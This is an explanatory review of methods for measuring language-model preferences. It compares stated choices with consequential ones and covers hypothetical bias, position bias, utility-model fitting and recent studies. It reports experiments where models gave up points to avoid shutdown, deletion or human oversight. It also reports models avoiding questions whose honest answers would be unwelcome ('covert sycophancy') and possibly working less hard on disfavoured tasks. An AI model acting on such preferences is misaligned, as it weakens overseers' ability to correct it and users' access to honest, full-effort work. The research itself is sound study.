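# Stated choices and consequential commitments: measuring what language models prefer, and how well the two methods agree

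## What the two methods measure and why they are compared

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, pick between options whenever a prompt offers them some. Researchers call the regularities in those picks preferences, and they have two basic ways of finding them. Suppose the options are putting forty words in alphabetical order and writing a crossword clue for each of the forty. A researcher can ask the model "Which of these two tasks would you prefer?" and record only its answer. Or the prompt can read "Choose one of these two tasks, then do it", and the model then sorts the words or writes the clues.

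Both prompts offer the same pair of tasks, so one might expect the same answer. If the model picks the clues both times, that is some reason to think both prompts picked up a single preference. If it names the clues when asked but sorts the words when it has to do the work, the explanation could lie in the model, in the wording of the two prompts or in chance. (Models normally generate text with a random element, and can answer one prompt differently on two occasions.)

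"Preference" here means a stable disposition to choose certain kinds of thing over others. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) use the word this way in *AI Revealed Preferences*, a study of twenty models that had to perform the tasks they chose. The definition leaves open whether a model feels anything about a task, and Wang and colleagues take no position on that. Because a preference must be stable, a model choosing crossword clues once is very little evidence of one. The model has to keep choosing them when the researcher repeats the prompt, swaps the order of the options and, ideally, rewords them.

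### Three kinds of choice

A stated choice is the option a model says it prefers when the answer has no consequences. In a consequential commitment, the researcher tells the model that its choice will take effect and then carries it out, so the model performs the task, accepts some disadvantage or goes without the alternative. A hypothetical scenario choice is a decision inside a described situation, with no effect outside the text.

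Choices in hypothetical scenarios are easy to mistake for commitments, because the prompt may describe consequences in great detail. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) calls the principles a model gives in reply to general questions "stated preferences" and its decisions in concrete, detailed scenarios "revealed preferences". Wang and colleagues describe one comparison in which the general question was whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. In the scenario, the model controlled a trolley heading for five people and had to say whether it would switch to a track where one person would die. In a variant, two people were on the other track.

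The trolley scenario was hypothetical, and Wang and colleagues object that the model had no good reason to believe it was facing an actual choice. This seems a good reason not to classify the experiment as a test of consequential choices. The experiment is still useful because it tests whether a model keeps to its general principles in a particular case. But the result could be the same whether or not the model's choices ever have consequences.

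Researchers use "revealed preference" to describe several methods. Nottingham, in a short literature review on Substack, lists three ways to elicit revealed preferences from models: putting them in game-like environments, extracting preferences from records of real use such as chat logs, and generating realistic scenarios to see how the model acts. Chat logs record what a model actually did, but usually nobody offered it a controlled pair of options. Generated scenarios are mostly hypothetical. Games can be hypothetical or consequential, depending on whether the points and penalties change anything the model does later. Readers therefore can't rely much on the label in a paper's title and have to check the procedure for what the model had to do or give up after it answered.

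### The economics behind the comparison

The vocabulary comes from economics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preferences in terms of choice and so eliminate reference to mental states. The approach is still called revealed preference, the term in the title of his 1948 paper "Consumption Theory in Terms of Revealed Preference". If a shopper buys basket A when basket B would have cost no more, she has revealed a preference for A over B. If she later buys B when she could have afforded A, no fixed ranking of the baskets explains both purchases, unless she ranks them equally. An economist can run this test using only receipts, without asking the shopper what she prefers.

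Most economists did not follow Samuelson in dropping the mental side, according to the same encyclopedia. Against Samuelson, Dietrich and List (2012) argue in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* that preferences are real phenomena and that choices give evidence about them, much as instruments give evidence about electrons. The dispute matters here because a strict behaviourist would see only two patterns of behaviour when a model says one thing and does another, and would have no obvious reason to be troubled by the mismatch. Comparing the methods is informative about a preference only if some common disposition could show up in both. A stable disposition is a weaker assumption than the mental states Dietrich and List have in mind, but it goes beyond a record of past choices, since it should predict choices the model has not yet made.

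Economists also found out fairly early that people's answers to hypothetical questions depart from what they do with real money. They call the difference hypothetical bias. List and Gallet (2001), in *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?*, pooled 29 experimental studies and found that people overstated their preferences in hypothetical settings by a factor of about 3 on average. (This is John List, the economist, and not the List of the mentalism paper.)

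That average may overstate the typical bias. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, by Murphy, Allen and colleagues, included only studies that used the same mechanism for the hypothetical and the real valuation, which left 28 studies and 83 observations. The mean ratio of hypothetical to actual value was 2.60, but the median was only 1.35, because a few extreme results, one of them above 25, pulled the mean up. In Kanya et al. (2019), hypothetical willingness to pay similarly averaged 3.2 times the actual figure, while the pooled estimate was 1.79. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, a meta-analysis of 462 observations from 87 studies, puts the overstatement at a factor of two. The bias looks real, but in a typical study it is probably well short of threefold.

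Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, define hypothetical bias as a deviation in either direction, because the direction varies between fields. In transport research, for example, one study they quote reports that people value saved travel time substantially less in surveys than their real journeys imply.

These ratios measure how far people inflate a sum of money, and a person can inflate every sum without changing a single choice, so the ratios don't predict how often a model's two answers will match. Someone who would really pay $10 for a lamp and $5 for a mug, but says $30 and $15, overstates by a factor of three and still ranks the lamp first both times. Murphy and colleagues cite a 1996 comparison by Carson and others in which hypothetical values and values inferred from market behaviour correlated at 0.89, which is consistent with people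 inflating amounts but keeping them in roughly the right order. Murphy and colleagues also found less bias where people chose between options than where they named a price. *Understanding hypothetical bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018), which covered 131 studies, likewise found that choice experiments help to reduce it. Researchers mostly test language models with choices between two options, so the human studies give less reason to expect a large gap there than the famous factor of three suggests.

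Haghani and colleagues collect the proposed explanations for why hypothetical answers differ from real choices, and say there is no consensus. The simplest is that respondents gain or lose nothing by their answers, so they have little reason to think hard or be truthful. They may also pick the answer that makes them look generous, or answer strategically, as when drivers who oppose a new toll road claim in a survey that they would never pay to use it. The wish to look good has a plausible counterpart in language models, because developers train them to give answers that people approve of, but the human studies cannot show that it affects what models say.

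The standard remedy is an incentive-compatible design, in which answering truthfully serves the chooser. A well-known example is the Vickrey auction, a sealed-bid sale in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose the lamp is worth $10 to a bidder. If she bids $7, she may lose it to a rival who bids $8, a price she would gladly have paid. If she bids $13, she may beat a rival's bid of $12 and have to pay $12 for it. Bidding $10 avoids both mistakes, so it is in her interest to bid what the lamp is worth to her.

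Wang and colleagues apply the same logic to models, with the task itself as the stake. A model that prefers writing clues to sorting words gets to write clues if it says so, and has to sort words if it misreports. This argument assumes that it matters to the model which task it performs. An experimenter who pays people in cash already has independent reason to think they want cash, but whether the task matters to a language model is part of what the experiment is meant to find out. If the model has no disposition either way, having to perform the task gives it no reason to answer differently, and its choice may depend on how the options are worded or where they appear on the page.

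Real consequences also come in degrees. Haghani and colleagues sort choice data into five classes of realism, which they illustrate with drivers choosing a route:

| Class of data | Example |
|---|---|
| Choice with no consequences | An online survey about toll roads |
| Choice with some real consequences | A driving simulator where participants pay real tolls |
| Realistic choice in the field | Researchers instruct people to make particular trips in their own cars |
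| Field choice that people know researchers are observing | GPS devices in participants' cars |
| Naturalistic choice | Location records from mobile phone companies |

Most of the human tests they count (39) compare the top row with the row below it. Letting a model perform the task it chose gives roughly the same kind of comparison, because the consequence is real but a researcher arranges it and sets the options. Only seven of the human tests used naturalistic data. The nearest equivalent for a model would be logs of ordinary use.

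### Why acting is not automatically better evidence

Economists who study human decisions have good reasons not to treat the enacted choice as the true preference and the stated choice as a guess at it. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes revealed preferences, which make sense of what a person did, from normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. Inattention, passivity, misinformation and short-sighted impulses can all make the two differ.

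Their clearest evidence comes from four companies that changed the default in their retirement savings plans. When employees had to sign up, between 25% and 43% had joined six months after being hired. When the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out, between 86% and 96% were in the plan. Both figures record what employees did with real money, but the new default is unlikely to have made half the workforce want to save.

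Limited self-control causes a different problem, which Beshears and colleagues illustrate with an example. A person gives future outcomes half the weight of present ones. An investment lowers her well-being by 4 units when she makes it and raises it by 6 units one period later. When she plans the investment in advance, both the loss and the gain are in the future, so she values it at −½ × 4 + ½ × 6 = 1 and intends to go ahead. When the time comes, the loss is immediate but the gain is still in the future, so the value falls to −4 + ½ × 6 = −1 and she backs out. Her stated plan and her action disagree, neither is accidental, and an adviser cannot tell from her behaviour alone which one to respect. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, a study that uses a model to estimate human preferences, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) give the more everyday example of people who believe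 that life is priceless but still fail to wear a seatbelt, and conclude that revealed-preference methods are "not automatically superior".

Present bias may have no counterpart in language models, which don't save for retirement, but passive choice plausibly does. Some models tend to choose whichever option is in a particular position in the prompt, much as employees tend to accept the default, even when they must carry out the choice. When Wang and colleagues had twenty models pick one of two questions and then answer it, six favoured one position strongly enough to choose it about 76% of the time or more, other things being equal. To a fair extent, those enacted choices revealed a preference for a position in the prompt.

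### Reliability, validity and the decisions at stake

The distinction between reliability and validity helps explain what has gone wrong in such a case. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A bathroom scale that shows 70 kilos now and 64 a minute later is unreliable, and we can tell this without knowing the person's true weight. A scale that shows 75 every morning for someone who weighs 70 is reliable but not valid. Likewise, a model that always takes the first option will give identical answers whenever a researcher repeats the prompts with the options in the same order, but those answers will contain no information about which tasks the model prefers.

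Researchers can check a method's reliability by running it twice. Validity is harder to check because it requires something to compare the method with. Haghani and colleagues describe two such comparisons. Criterion validity is agreement with an outside standard that researchers already trust to approximate the truth. Convergent validity is agreement between different methods meant to measure the same thing, without assuming that either is right. Studies of hypothetical bias mostly test criterion validity, and Murphy and colleagues explicitly assume that actual payments are unbiased measures of what people are willing to pay. Nobody has justified a similar assumption about language models' consequential commitments, so comparing them with stated choices tests convergent validity. The result is a rate of agreement, which researchers can correct for chance with Cohen's kappa.

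How much a poor result would matter depends on the use. The most practical case is delegation to agents, meaning models that carry out multi-step work with tools such as web search. Wang and colleagues point out that a model with preferences over tasks may steer conversations towards the ones it favours, or work less hard on the others. A commitment is closer to that behaviour than an interview is. However, employers mostly assign work rather than offer a choice, and a model that avoids alphabetical sorting when it has an alternative may still sort well when it has none.

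A model's own statements are weak evidence for a developer's claim that its aims do not conflict with those of its users, because training shapes what a model says about itself along with everything else. The stability of a model's preferences also matters for safety. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up with what it started with and less money. Economists call this a Dutch book, and Wang and colleagues list it among the security risks of models without stable preferences.

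The third use is welfare assessment, which means judging whether a model has interests that deserve consideration and what they are. Anthropic has reported task preferences in the system cards (the technical documents that accompany a release) for Claude 4 and Claude Mythos, though Wang and colleagues note that these reports compare tasks on only a few dimensions, such as difficulty and urgency. An assessor would presumably want something like the normative preferences described by Beshears and colleagues. There is broad agreement that people have actual interests and that a default on an enrolment form can obscure them. But if a model names one task and performs another, the assessor would first have to establish that the model has an interest that either answer could misrepresent.

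## How to elicit stated choices

Researchers ask a model to choose between two options, as in the question about crossword clues and alphabetical order. They repeat this for many pairs and combine the answers into a score for each option. Several recent studies adapt the procedure from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025).

### Options and prompts

Almost anything that can be described in a sentence can be an option. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 outcomes, including "You receive a kayak", a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid that devastates the Earth. But an experimenter can't cut global poverty because a model chose that option. Comparing stated choices with consequential commitments requires options that someone can deliver, and tasks are the obvious candidates.

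The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of options. Twelve options form 66 pairs, and 500 form 124,750. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) compares all 10,296 pairs of 144 scenarios ten times each, which took 102,960 calls to the model. Mazeika and colleagues reduced the number of calls by starting with random pairs, computing provisional scores, and then concentrating on outcomes with similar scores or few comparisons so far. Comparing outcomes with very different scores, such as a kayak and an asteroid impact, adds little information. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses a similar adaptive scheme with 12,500 comparisons for 500 items, about a tenth of the possible pairs.

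The usual prompt is a forced choice. Mazeika and colleagues ask "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?", label the two outcomes A and B, and tell the model to reply with one letter. This stops the model from giving the noncommittal answer it may have been trained to give. But a model with no preference must still pick one, and adding a neutral option can considerably change the measured agreement between methods.

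### Order, repetition and parsing

Position bias, the tendency to choose an option because of its position, affects stated choices as well as enacted ones. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examines 27 runs in which models chose between two texts. The order of the texts decided the answer on 8% to 84% of items, depending on the run, with a median of 40%. Yazan (2026), in *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, asked four models which of two qualities, such as honesty or pride, a future update should improve. Nearly half of the decisive choices by Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B flipped when the qualities swapped places.

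In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a model picked the same winner in 98.6% of 493 identical requests, but swapping the order of the two options changed between 8% and 9% of its answers. It favoured the second option in one set of questions and had almost no preference for either position in another, so a correction estimated on one set may not work for the next. It is safest to ask about every pair in both orders. Yazan counts a pair as a tie when the two orders give conflicting answers, which moves scores towards 50% but does not create false winners.

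Researchers should also ask each question in a new conversation. A model that can see its earlier answers may repeat them to stay consistent, and researchers would then mistake the repeats for independent answers.

How often to repeat a question depends on the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. Mazeika and colleagues sent each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1 to get a rough probability for each choice. Repeats add little at temperature 0. Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, asked eight models at that temperature which of two films they preferred, and between 95.9% and 100% of repeated answers matched the majority answer for the pair. A researcher with access to the model's output probabilities can read the probabilities of "A" and "B" without repeating the question.

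Researchers need a rule for handling replies that name neither option. Yazan records refusals as a separate outcome, while Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, exclude unreadable replies. The rule hardly matters when almost every reply is just the letter of an option, as in Yazan's data, but it matters a great deal when some options are harmful tasks. A model may refuse to choose between two such tasks, and discarding those refusals leaves little information about either.

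### From choices to scores

A utility model turns the choices into one score per option. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, gives each option a positive strength α and puts the probability of choosing i over j at αᵢ / (αᵢ + αⱼ). To allow for position bias, multiply the strength of whichever option comes first by a factor g:

P(i wins when i comes first) = gαᵢ / (gαᵢ + αⱼ)

The first position has an advantage if g is above 1, and the second does if g is below 1. Papers usually write this with logarithms, using s = ln α as the score and b = ln g as the position term. The log-odds of choosing the first option are then sᵢ − sⱼ + b. *DIAL* (2026) applies this version to language models that judge texts and traces it to Davidson and Beaver (1977).

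Suppose a model has three possible tasks: writing crossword clues, translating a recipe and sorting words. A researcher asks about two of the pairs, 20 times in each order, and gets these invented counts:

| Pair | First option | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| Clues or recipe | Clues | Clues 16, recipe 4 |
| Clues or recipe | Recipe | Clues 10, recipe 10 |
| Recipe or sorting | Recipe | Recipe 16, sorting 4 |
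| Recipe or sorting | Sorting | Recipe 10, sorting 10 |

With the clues first, the odds favour them 4 to 1, so g × (α_clues / α_recipe) = 4. With the recipe first, the odds are even, so (α_clues / α_recipe) / g = 1. Multiplying the equations cancels g and gives (α_clues / α_recipe)² = 4, so the clues are twice as strong as the recipe, and g is also 2. If the researcher had always listed the clues first, the clues would have looked four times as strong as the recipe.

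The same calculation makes the recipe twice as strong as sorting, so the strengths are 4 for clues, 2 for the recipe and 1 for sorting. Only the ratios matter, because doubling every strength would leave the predictions unchanged. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) gives two ways to fix the scale: choose one option as the reference, or make the log-scores sum to zero. The second gives log-scores of 0.69 for clues, 0 for the recipe and −0.69 for sorting, with a position term of 0.69.

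These scores also predict the choice between the pair the researcher never asked about. Clues should beat sorting with probability 8/9 when they come first and 2/3 when they come second, or about 18 and 13 times out of 20. Real counts rarely fit this neatly, so software searches for the strengths that make the observed choices most probable. An option that wins every comparison would get an infinite strength, so Jee and Shaw add small artificial counts to prevent this.

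Many studies leave out the position term and pool the two orders. In the example, pooling gives clues 26 wins out of 40 against the recipe, or 65%, while the corrected figure is 67%. The error grows with the bias. *OSCAR* (2026) shows that when the fitted formula ignores the position effect, raising that effect from 0 to 4 on the log-odds scale lowers a judge's apparent sensitivity to quality from 1 to 0.08. A model with real preferences and a strong position bias can therefore look almost indifferent.

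Mazeika and colleagues interpret position bias as indifference. When offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option came first. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when the sum was $1,000. They also found that averaging over both orders made the remaining choices easier to predict. But a choice model with a term for position would account for the same pattern, because position decides the answer whenever the two options' scores are close enough. GPT-4o's answers therefore show that $3,000 and the car have similar scores, but not necessarily equal ones. Treating every such pair as 50–50 may erase weak preferences, which matters if the researcher later checks agreement pair by pair.

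Mazeika and colleagues fit a Thurstonian model instead of Bradley-Terry. It treats the utility of an option as a quantity that varies from one occasion to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The option with the higher utility on that occasion wins, so

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the gap into a probability. The useful difference is the variance. Bradley-Terry has one number per option, so it cannot represent an option that draws erratic answers. In the Thurstonian model, a large σ pulls all of that option's comparisons towards 50%. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* sets σ to 1 for every item, and the two models are then almost interchangeable. Fitted to the corrected probabilities in the example, both predict that clues beat sorting about 80% of the time.

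We can't tell from either model whether an option won because it was attractive or because the alternative was unattractive. Jee and Shaw raise this problem about their own result, in which critically acclaimed films beat commercial hits. Including a baseline option such as "do nothing" helps because it gives the scale a meaningful zero.

### What *Utility Engineering* found

Mazeika and colleagues ran the procedure on 23 models and compared the results with each model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The more capable models chose more decisively and produced fewer of the circular preferences, or cycles, that expose an agent to a Dutch book. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle. The utilities fitted to more capable models also predicted held-out choices more accurately.

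Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions instead of A/B ones, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The researchers conclude that value systems emerge in language models "in a meaningful sense".

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) repeated the elicitation with seven newer models and predicted 94% of held-out choices on average, so the basic finding that models choose coherently seems solid. Some of the apparent growth in coherence with capability could be a decline in position bias. Mazeika and colleagues report that position effects become rarer in larger models, and a model that answers by position looks indecisive once the researcher averages over both orders. The decline is not universal, since Claude Sonnet 5, a much newer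 model than any in the original study, often changed its answers in Yazan's study when the options were reordered.

### Checking the answers

A cycle rate means little without a baseline. Three options give three pairwise choices and eight possible patterns of answers. Two of those patterns are cycles, so a model that made each choice at random would produce cycles 25% of the time. Jee and Shaw found rates between 3.8% and 12.7% for films, which is well below chance but far above the figure in *Utility Engineering*, perhaps because two admired films are much closer in value than a kayak and an asteroid. Cycle rates from different sets of options are therefore not directly comparable.

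Held-out prediction has a similar problem. The researcher fits the utility model to some of the pairs and counts how often it predicts the language model's choice on the others. Jee and Shaw report accuracies of 69% to 83%. They deliberately concentrated their sampling on closely matched films, and no ranking can reliably predict a choice that the language model makes inconsistently. They estimate that the fitted scores reach 82–90% of the accuracy that the models' consistency allows.

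Jee and Shaw tested stability under rewording by asking four of the models which film they preferred, which they liked more, and which was closer to their taste. The average rank correlations between the resulting lists were 0.84 to 0.88. Repeated runs with identical wording correlated at 0.83 to 0.93 across the eight models, so these changes of wording added little variation beyond ordinary noise. When the prompt asked for a recommendation to a general audience, the correlation with the other lists fell to around 0.3, which shows that the verb in the question needs as much thought as the options. The drop doesn't necessarily mean the preferences are unstable, since a person might also recommend a film other than her favourite.

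Mazeika and colleagues varied the language, punctuation, option labels and phrasing for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and the utilities remained highly correlated. Yazan varied whether the update would go to the model itself or to another AI assistant. Most rankings hardly changed, but for Claude Sonnet 5, pride went from winning 18% of its comparisons to winning 37%.

The reply format can matter even when the question stays the same. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between pairs drawn from twelve tasks, without having to perform them. They answered once in free text of up to 1,000 tokens (word fragments) and once in a structured format that allowed only the two options. With "do nothing" as the zero point, each task's rating had the same sign in both formats and for both models, but some ratings differed in size by more than their margins of error. Refusals explain part of this difference,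 because both models often declined in free text to choose between two tasks they rated low. Free text also lets a model reason before answering, so the comparison changes both the reply format and the room for reasoning.

### Varying the strength of an option

Ajayi and colleagues argue that fitting a utility function to a fixed list of outcomes is too easy a test. If a model has coherent values, its choices should also respond sensibly when an option gets better or worse. They took statements from the *Utility Engineering* list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three weaker and three stronger versions of each, forming a seven-step ladder. Their instructions use the example of a generator that ranges from poor quality to excellent. They kept 100 ladders after an audit done mostly by a second model.

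They compared every step with the same 30 outside statements, 20 times per pair, with ten in each order. This gave each model 3,000 curves, each showing how often each of a ladder's seven steps won against one outside statement. A curve passes if the win rate never falls from one step to the next, so a drop from 50% to 48% anywhere is a failure. Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5% of curves passed, ranging from 10.1% for a GLM-4.5 base model, which has had no training as an assistant, to 80.1% for Opus 4.6 with reasoning.

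Ladders with an unclear order can't explain most of the failures. When models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average. GPT-5.4 with reasoning did so 99.4% of the time, yet only 58.6% of its curves passed. When the versions were compared with an outside statement instead, it sometimes chose the better version less often than the worse one.

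The pass mark is strict, though, and many failures were probably small dips. On average, the best-fitting curve that never falls explained 93% of the variation in win rates, and 77.2% of curves showed a statistically reliable trend. The test also lets flat curves pass, so a model that always answered "A" would produce a 50% win rate at every step and pass every time. A model that chose saving a child over all seven versions of the generator would reasonably pass too, but without showing any sensitivity to the generator's quality. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate but the lowest share of curves with a reliable trend (58.0%), so flat curves may explain part of its lead.

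This complicates the result for reasoning. Letting the models reason before answering raised the pass rate in all three sizes of GPT-5.4:

| Model | Curves passed, no reasoning | Curves passed, reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

In the three GPT-5.4 models, reasoning also reduced the share of curves with a reliable trend, which suggests that some of the gain came from choices that no longer varied along the ladder. In GLM-4.5 Hybrid, reasoning lowered the pass rate. Studies of stated choices should therefore report results with and without reasoning separately.

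Mini also did better than the full-size GPT-5.4 in both conditions, which Ajayi and colleagues treat as evidence against the claim that coherence grows with scale. They acknowledge that developers often train small models on the output of large ones, so comparing small and large models doesn't isolate the effect of size. The two studies also measured different things, and larger models could well produce fewer cycles on a fixed list without responding more consistently when the options change.

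### Why consistent answers may not carry over

All of these checks test only reliability within one kind of question, so they won't detect an influence that pushes every answer the same way. Suppose training has given a model a habit of naming the more creative-sounding task. It names clues over the recipe, the recipe over sorting and clues over sorting. There are no cycles, the third answer is predictable from the other two, and all three would probably stay the same if the questions were reworded. Now suppose that when the model has to do the work, it picks the task that needs the shortest output, which reverses the order. Its choices would again pass the checks, but the two methods would disagree on every pair.

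Answers can differ between formats even when none of them has consequences. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a user and asked what that user would pay for various flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They also asked how far the price of one offer would have to change for the user to find it as good as another. If a user values one flight at $300 and another at $250, and both cost $200, the first could cost $50 more before the two were equally attractive. The models' answers showed large, persistent departures from this arithmetic, particularly between the two kinds of question. These judgments concerned a user's preferences, not the models' own, but they show that a score from one type of question need not predict answers to another. Mazeika and colleagues describe a similar mismatch in GPT-4o.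 Its pairwise choices implied that it valued lives in some countries more than in others, but they note that it may deny any such preference when asked directly.

Choices with real effects differ from stated choices in more than wording. The models in *Utility Engineering* never received the kayak or the money. Wang and colleagues class the method as one of stated preferences, and so do Mazeika and colleagues themselves. Zhou and Ackerman later offered models their preferred outcomes as a reward for good writing, but the writing did not improve.

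## How to make a choice consequential

It is hard to give a language model's choices consequences, because a model has no money to lose and, in most experiments, keeps no memory after the conversation ends. Researchers have tried describing penalties and rewards inside a game, making the model perform the task it picks, and giving it choices with lasting effects, such as ending the conversation.

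### Penalties and rewards in a game

An animal that puts up with cold to reach better food, but gives up when the cold becomes severe, appears to weigh the cold against the food. Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, adapted this kind of experiment for nine language models. They instructed each model to maximise its points, which it earned by picking 1, 2 or 3 and receiving that many. In one version, picking 3 also brings a moment of pain, either rated in the prompt from 1 to 10 or described in words from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". In another, picking 2 brings a moment of pleasure. They ran each prompt 50 times per model. When the prompt mentioned neither pain nor pleasure, all nine models picked 3 every time.

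Four of the nine models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Command R+) gave up the extra point once the pain or pleasure passed a certain level in at least one version. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided even the mildest pain. Command R+ avoided "extremely intense" pain but accepted "excruciating" pain to get the point, perhaps because it misjudged which term describes worse pain.

No model received any pain, so these choices were hypothetical. Keeling and colleagues offer two readings of the trade-offs, and we can't tell from the game which is right. A model may represent how strongly pain would motivate a person and use this to imitate a human player, or the representation may motivate the model itself.

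Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, replaced pain with things that could conceivably happen to a model: reduced computing power, restricted capabilities, human oversight, shutdown and deletion. The one reward was free time. They tested eight models at levels from 0 to 10, with 50 runs per level, and fitted a curve to each model's choices:

P(choose 3) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁ × level))

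The curve crosses 50% at −β₀/β₁, called the switching point. If β₁ is negative and the switching point is 4, the model usually takes the extra point at levels below 4 and declines it at levels above 4.

Level 0 is a useful check because the prompt defines it as no penalty, so a model that cares about the points should pick 3. For GPT-4o and shutdown, β₁ was −0.40 and the switching point was −5.56, which makes β₀ about −2.2 and the chance of picking 3 at level 0 only about 10%. GPT-4o seems to have reacted more to the mention of shutdown than to the amount. The same calculation for free time gives about 10%, so the model apparently gave up points for no free time.

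Claude Opus 4.1 did better on deletion: it picked 3 when the chance of deletion was zero and avoided 3 from 10% upwards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept picking 3 until the chance reached 50%. Since 3 is worth only one point more than 2, Sonnet 4.5 was accepting a 40% chance of deletion for one extra point, and points had no use in the game. Either deletion mattered very little to the model or, more plausibly, the model did not take the threat seriously.

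Mikaelson and colleagues found a statistically significant effect of the stake's level in 23 of the 48 combinations of model and stake, but counted only five as coherent trade-offs. Five is probably too low. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from one extreme to the other as the restriction on its capabilities increased, but they classed this as a weak trade-off because the change was not steady enough. Only one combination, Gemini 2.5 Pro with restricted capabilities, reached the top category. Even that result is hard to interpret, because the prompt printed in the appendix defines the scale of restriction by the length of a shutdown.

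A model might also avoid shutdown because it would then be unable to earn points in later rounds. Mikaelson and colleagues therefore repeated the game and told the models that this was the final round. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices barely changed. GPT-5's aversion to restricted capabilities was no longer statistically significant, which they treat as partial support for the explanation based on future points. But β₁ only moved from −0.20 to −0.16, and the repeat used 10 runs per level instead of 50, so the smaller sample may explain the change in significance.

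They acknowledge that they could not deliver these outcomes. For example, an outside researcher cannot grant free time to a commercial model. They also mention a concern in the AI welfare literature about the ethics of promising models rewards that never come.

### Tasks the model has to perform

Tasks are much easier to deliver because the model produces the consequence itself by doing the work. Wang and colleagues used this approach in all three experiments in *AI Revealed Preferences*. They tested 20 models from ten providers, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In each trial, the model wrote A or B on the first line and then worked on the task it had chosen.

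| Experiment | The two options | Trials per model |
|---|---|---|
| Lists | A shorter and a longer version of one task | 900 |
| Questions | Questions from two different categories | 900 |
| Occupational tasks | Tasks from two different economic sectors | 720 |

In the first experiment, one list was always twice as long as the other. Three tasks were tedious (sorting words, converting temperatures and writing Roman numerals), and the other three were creative (crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms). For most tasks, the pairs ranged from 5 and 10 items to 80 and 160.

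Wang and colleagues averaged the probability of choosing the shorter list over the range of output lengths, then subtracted the average for creative tasks from the average for tedious ones. A model that chose the shorter list 80% of the time for tedious tasks and 50% of the time for creative ones would have a gap of 0.3. A general dislike of long answers should affect both kinds of task, so it would not produce a gap.

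Most models were more inclined to choose the shorter list when the task was tedious, and this difference tended to be larger in more capable models. Its correlation with an index of general intelligence was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 among the nine that never do, though the second correlation is not statistically significant (p = 0.10).

The tasks differed in more than tedium, however. Sorting and conversion have right answers, unlike writing metaphors, so every extra item is another chance to make a mistake. A model trained to be accurate might prefer 80 conversions to 160 to avoid mistakes, and a more capable model might be better at anticipating its own. Tedious tasks without right answers, such as writing dozens of nearly identical product descriptions, would help to distinguish an aversion to tedium from an aversion to mistakes.

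The second experiment used 180 real questions from Quora, in nine categories, plus 20 "leisure" questions. To create the leisure questions, Wang and colleagues let the models write about anything they liked, then had Llama 3.3 70B invent questions that those texts could answer. For example, an essay about fungi became a casual question about what makes fungi so special.

Nearly every model preferred the leisure questions to every category of human question. Explaining concepts and troubleshooting came next, while requests for recommendations and ethical judgments ranked low with all 20 models. The gap between the top and bottom categories was typically over 600 points on the Elo scale (the rating system used in chess), so a model would choose the top category over the bottom one about 97% of the time.

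"Leisure" may be a misleading name, since the model still has to write an answer. The leisure questions were also the only ones in this experiment that a language model had written, so the models may have chosen them partly for their wording. Wang and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling Llama to imitate the casual style and imperfect grammar of real questions.

They also analysed 514 questions that the models had labelled for 15 features. A question scored 310 Elo points lower if an honest answer was very likely to be unwelcome to the person asking. Other things being equal, a model would choose such a question over one without this problem about 14% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this "covert sycophancy", and suggest that models now avoid giving unwelcome answers where earlier ones flattered their users. This goes further than the data, because the models always had another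 question to answer. The experiment does not show whether they would dodge or soften an unwelcome truth if the user had asked about nothing else.

The third experiment used 180 tasks from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional work. Models favoured professional, scientific and technical services, and tended to avoid real estate, retail and finance. The median correlation between two models' rankings was 0.53 for sectors, lower than the 0.79 for question categories.

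The occupational experiment is the weakest of the three as a test of consequential commitments. To save money, Wang and colleagues cut each response off at 300 tokens, or roughly 200 words, which is too short for most professional tasks. The models therefore only began the work, though the limit could not have influenced their choices because they did not know about it.

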